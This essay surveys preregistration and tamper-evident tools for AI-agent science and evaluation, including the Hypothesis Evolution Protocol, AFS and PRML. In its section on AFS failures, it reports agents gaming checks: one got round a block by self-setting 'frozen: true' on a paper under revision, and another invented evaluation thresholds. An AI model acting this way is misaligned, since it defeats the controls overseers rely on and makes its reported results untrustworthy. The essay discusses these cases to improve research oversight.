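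A system that records how strongly an agent believes each hypothesis shows hints of this problem. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) gave an agent three research questions about crystal structures. Every hypothesis to which the agent initially assigned a probability above 0.7 ended up as "supported". Takahara and Mizoguchi say this could be because the agent was confident only when it was right, or because it did not test those hypotheses severely enough. Their figures raise a further concern. Hypotheses that the agent made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, and the system allows a verdict of "supported" at 0.8 or above, so a typical merged hypothesis met the threshold before its first new test.

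Forecasts offer a partial defence. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) lists the expected result and its baseline among the things evaluators should document before a run. In the example, the registry could also ask a few outsiders, or models from other companies, how likely the plan is to succeed, and seal their answers with it. If they all say 98%, readers will know that a success is unimpressive. This works less well when only the agent knows that a hypothesis is safe, for example because the agent has already tested it privately.

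### A flawed metric

Suppose the scoring script compares text, so it marks "1/2" as wrong when the answer key says "0.5". The duplicated training examples come from a textbook that uses fractions. A model trained without them writes more decimals, and the measured error rate falls by two points although the model is no better at arithmetic. The gate prints "supported", all the hashes match, and anyone who repeats the study gets the same result.

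Freezing the plan can make this worse, since a registered result looks more trustworthy and the team may hesitate to change the script. The people who designed the metric are also unlikely to see what is wrong with it. They can test the script before the freeze on answers they know to be right or wrong, but this catches the flaw only if they think to include fractions. A more reliable check is for people to mark a random sample of real answers after the run, without knowing which model wrote them. In the example, two of the original 20 percentage points of error are false, so about ten of every 100 answers marked wrong are right, and someone who checks 100 of them would almost certainly notice.

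A plan can also require several measures that fail in different ways. One of Panossian's measures was how often a program from one model was closer to its partner from the other model than to programs for other theories. This score could improve just because the other programs had moved further away, so the plan also required partners to get closer in absolute terms.

Panossian also scored everything on two scales, which gave different results for the promising finding in the second stage. On one scale, the partners became clearly more similar. On the other, the effect was about a tenth as large and fell short of the planned minimum. The plan did not specify which scale was right, but it required success on both, so Panossian could not pick the more favorable one afterwards. If the plan had included only one scale, readers would not have learned how much the size of the effect depended on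 the choice of scale.

### Registering every hypothesis

Several proposals would build parts of this pipeline into AI research systems. The most ambitious, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), calls for a central public repository in which AI systems must register each hypothesis before running any simulation or automated laboratory test. People often skip preregistration because it is extra work, but software can register a plan with a single automatic request, so omitting that request would be a deliberate act. Automatic registration is already technically easy, since *prereg* can submit a plan to OSF without human input.

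Bisht and colleagues measured how varied AI-generated hypotheses are, but did not test registration itself. They asked 12 models from four companies for new hypotheses extending each of about 100 scientific papers. Hypotheses from different companies' models were nearly as similar to each other as repeated answers from a single model (similarity scores of 0.64 versus 0.72 in materials science, and 0.69 versus 0.76 in biology). Asking ten models once each, instead of one model ten times, raised the effective number of distinct hypotheses in materials science only from 2.9 to 3.6.

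This strengthens the case for a shared repository in a way the paper doesn't mention. If agents at twenty laboratories think of the same useless training change and each honestly tests it once, a false positive is as likely as when one laboratory runs twenty tests. Each laboratory's log would look perfect, and only a record covering all of them would show the other attempts.

Registration before every simulation would also make most pilots visible. But the repository would accumulate an enormous number of hypotheses, and an agent could register both a claim and its opposite. The repository would be useful only if each entry also had to receive a result.

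### Systems that keep the record for the agent

Takahara and Mizoguchi's system, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, gives an agent tools for proposing hypotheses, attaching evidence and updating its beliefs. The system records each event in a hash chain. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and refuted only if it is 0.2 or less.

They compared it with an ordinary planning agent in three runs each. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief, whereas the agent with the protocol regularly went from test to evidence to updated belief. This difference is not very surprising, because only the agent with the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs. The experiment shows that an agent will use the protocol, but it did not measure whether the agent's conclusions are correct more often as a result.

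The larger weakness is that the agent chooses its own probabilities and certifies its own evidence. The hash chain preserves those judgements but doesn't ensure they are sound. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest replacing the agent's judgement with automatic checks or an independent auditor.

*Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes AFS, a stricter platform that will not start an experiment until a frozen preregistration exists. One part of the system runs the experiment, and another decides what the results mean for the hypothesis. The platform also counts for itself how many planned conditions the evidence meets. In one case an agent reported that it had met 11 of 12, but the platform counted none because the agent had added a prefix to every condition's name. The evidence may have been fine, but the agent could not write the paper until someone resolved the mismatch.

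The team's failures are more informative than its successes. In one, an agent tried to freeze a paper that reviewers had sent back for revision. The platform blocked this, so the agent saved the paper again with the field "frozen: true" and openly recorded why. AFS now rejects any file that sets this field itself. In another, the platform required a numerical threshold for a historical question with nothing to measure, so the agent made up a rule that a 30-year gap would weaken the hypothesis and a 20-year gap would refute it. AFS now requires a source for every threshold, but an agent may still cite a weak source for a threshold it made up.

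IdeaHorizon presents two completed projects as illustrations but no benchmark. In one, an unattended simulation study, the system refuted its own preregistered hypothesis by comparing it with an exact solution. That is encouraging, but it is a single case that the platform's developers chose.

### PRML and the missing link to the run

PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is a much smaller proposal, for claims such as "this model is at least 85% accurate". Before the test, the evaluator fills in nine fields in a file with a canonical form, including the metric, threshold, dataset hash and random seed. The software hashes the file and can add a signed timestamp and an entry in a public log.

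The documentation on PyPI, the main repository for Python software, gives an example with a threshold of 0.85 and a measured accuracy of 0.934. The software prints "PASS". If someone lowers the threshold to 0.80 after registration, it prints "TAMPERED", even though the model would pass either way. The software can't determine whether 0.85 was a demanding threshold, and the documentation explicitly leaves that judgment to the people who set it.

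The documentation says that a PRML receipt, like any timestamp, doesn't show that the test came later. The receipt also doesn't show that the result is true, because the evaluator types in the measured accuracy, and someone who got 0.71 could type 0.934. The developer's funding request on Manifund, *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, describes the lack of a standard link between the plan and the run as the main remaining technical gap and asks for $13,000 to close it. In the invented pipeline, the runner and the gate provide that link.

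The developer has used PRML for at least one substantial test, which evaluated a watermark for AI-generated text. The plan fixed six thresholds on 11 October 2026, before the main run. The page reports all 12 outcomes, of which eight met their thresholds and four did not.

Few others use PRML so far. The UK AI Security Institute lists a PRML add-on for its testing software, and the OECD lists PRML in a catalogue of tools it doesn't vet. The developer publicly predicted that at least three outsiders would contribute within 14 days, but none did. The developer wrote all four versions of the software alone, and in Manifund's *Independent cryptographic review of PRML* asks for money to have someone else try to break it. At the time of that request, no customer had paid for a pilot.

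The developer has also said that the project will go into maintenance unless, by 1 February 2027, someone requires a PRML receipt, pays for work that uses it or builds it into a larger testing framework. The original deadline was 1 December 2026, and fewer outcomes counted as success. The developer announced the change openly, as amendments should be announced, but it made the test easier to pass.

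One assurance firm told the developer that it already agrees on its criteria with the client before testing. This is a good objection when the firm and its client are the only readers, since both have the agreement. A regulator or a member of the public would still have to take their word for the date of the agreement.

### How many evaluations have a registered plan

Reuel and colleagues have the broadest evidence on adoption. Their Evaluation Cards combine public information on 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The cards include a field for a link to a preregistration, which is filled in for 0.0% of the benchmarks. None of the benchmarks had a link, since even one would have rounded to 0.2%.

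This figure is weaker evidence about practice than it seems, though PRML's developer cites it as proof of a gap. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left pre-run commitments and pilots out of the cards' main scope, and they plan to connect the cards to preregistration systems later. Their sources are mostly leaderboards and existing documentation, which have little reason to include such a link. Studies such as Panossian's and *ContextEcho* show that some people who test language models do preregister.

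The zero is also less surprising given what the other fields show, since people who don't publish a model's temperature are unlikely to publish a frozen plan. Reuel and colleagues found that 93.9% of results didn't state the temperature, and 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, developers supplied none of these basic settings and outsiders supplied 17%.

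PRML's developer also read 29 case studies from a Singapore government programme for testing AI systems. The programme asks participants to publish the thresholds they use to interpret results, but a reader could work out the rule for a good result in only three of the 29. The developer has an interest in finding such gaps, but has published the judgement on each document so that others can dispute it.

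### Does binding slow exploration?

The main objection to binding experiments to their plans is that scientists revise their goals as results come in, and an unexpected result may be the most valuable one. Bisht and colleagues make both points, though they favour registration. An agent that had to register and defend every idea would probably try fewer ideas, and safer ones.

The IdeaHorizon team has some evidence of the harm badly designed controls can do. An earlier version of AFS checked each stage after it was done and stopped runs that failed. In 324 records, the team found 87 cases in which a run failed a check, and in 76 of them (87%) it never passed. The part of the system that wrote papers started 17 times and never finished. The team removed these automatic verdicts and now blocks a few specific actions in advance, such as starting an experiment without a frozen plan. The figures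 come from the team's own projects, and the earlier version may have been right to stop some of the runs.

The best reply is to leave exploration free and bind only the test that follows. In the invented example, the agent can try anything in its 50 pilots as long as the cluster logs them. In studies of existing records, AFS similarly lets an exploratory run suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it. Logging adds almost no overhead. The pilots take 100 training runs and the confirmatory test takes 40, so binding increases the number of training runs by 40%.

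Exploration and confirmation also need separate data. The agent tunes its ideas on its own questions, and the custodian's 200,000 stay hidden. Takahara and Mizoguchi did something similar on a small scale by having their agent check its final rules on compounds it had not examined while forming them. Splitting the data is easy when a program can generate new questions, but in a survey of 500 patients, holding back half leaves both halves with little statistical power.

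When a confirmatory test suggests a better idea, the agent can freeze a new plan and run another round, as Mu and colleagues did in their study of water networks. *Verify, Don't Trust* (2026) describes AI agents that develop models for recommending videos. The agents can use everything they have learned to plan the next round, but a researcher must approve each round before they run it. Each round's plan is read-only but has no hash that outsiders could check. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* used hashes. When the team added a paragraph to its prompt for two of its three tests, it froze a separate plan for the new round and kept the old one.

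Running more rounds raises the chance of a false positive. Each round of the invented study uses 40,000 questions, so the custodian has enough for five. If the true reduction were exactly one point, each round would have a 2.5% chance of wrongly printing "supported", and the chance of this happening at least once in five rounds would be 12%. Using 99% intervals would lower that 12% to 2.5%, but the agent would need more models per round to keep the same chance of detecting a real improvement.

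The objection is strongest when a second round is impossible. A company may be able to afford only one training run of its largest model, and if the agent notices something unexpected in it, the company has no fresh run to test the idea on. The company should still publish the finding as exploratory. It can then register a prediction for its next large model, even if that model is a year away.
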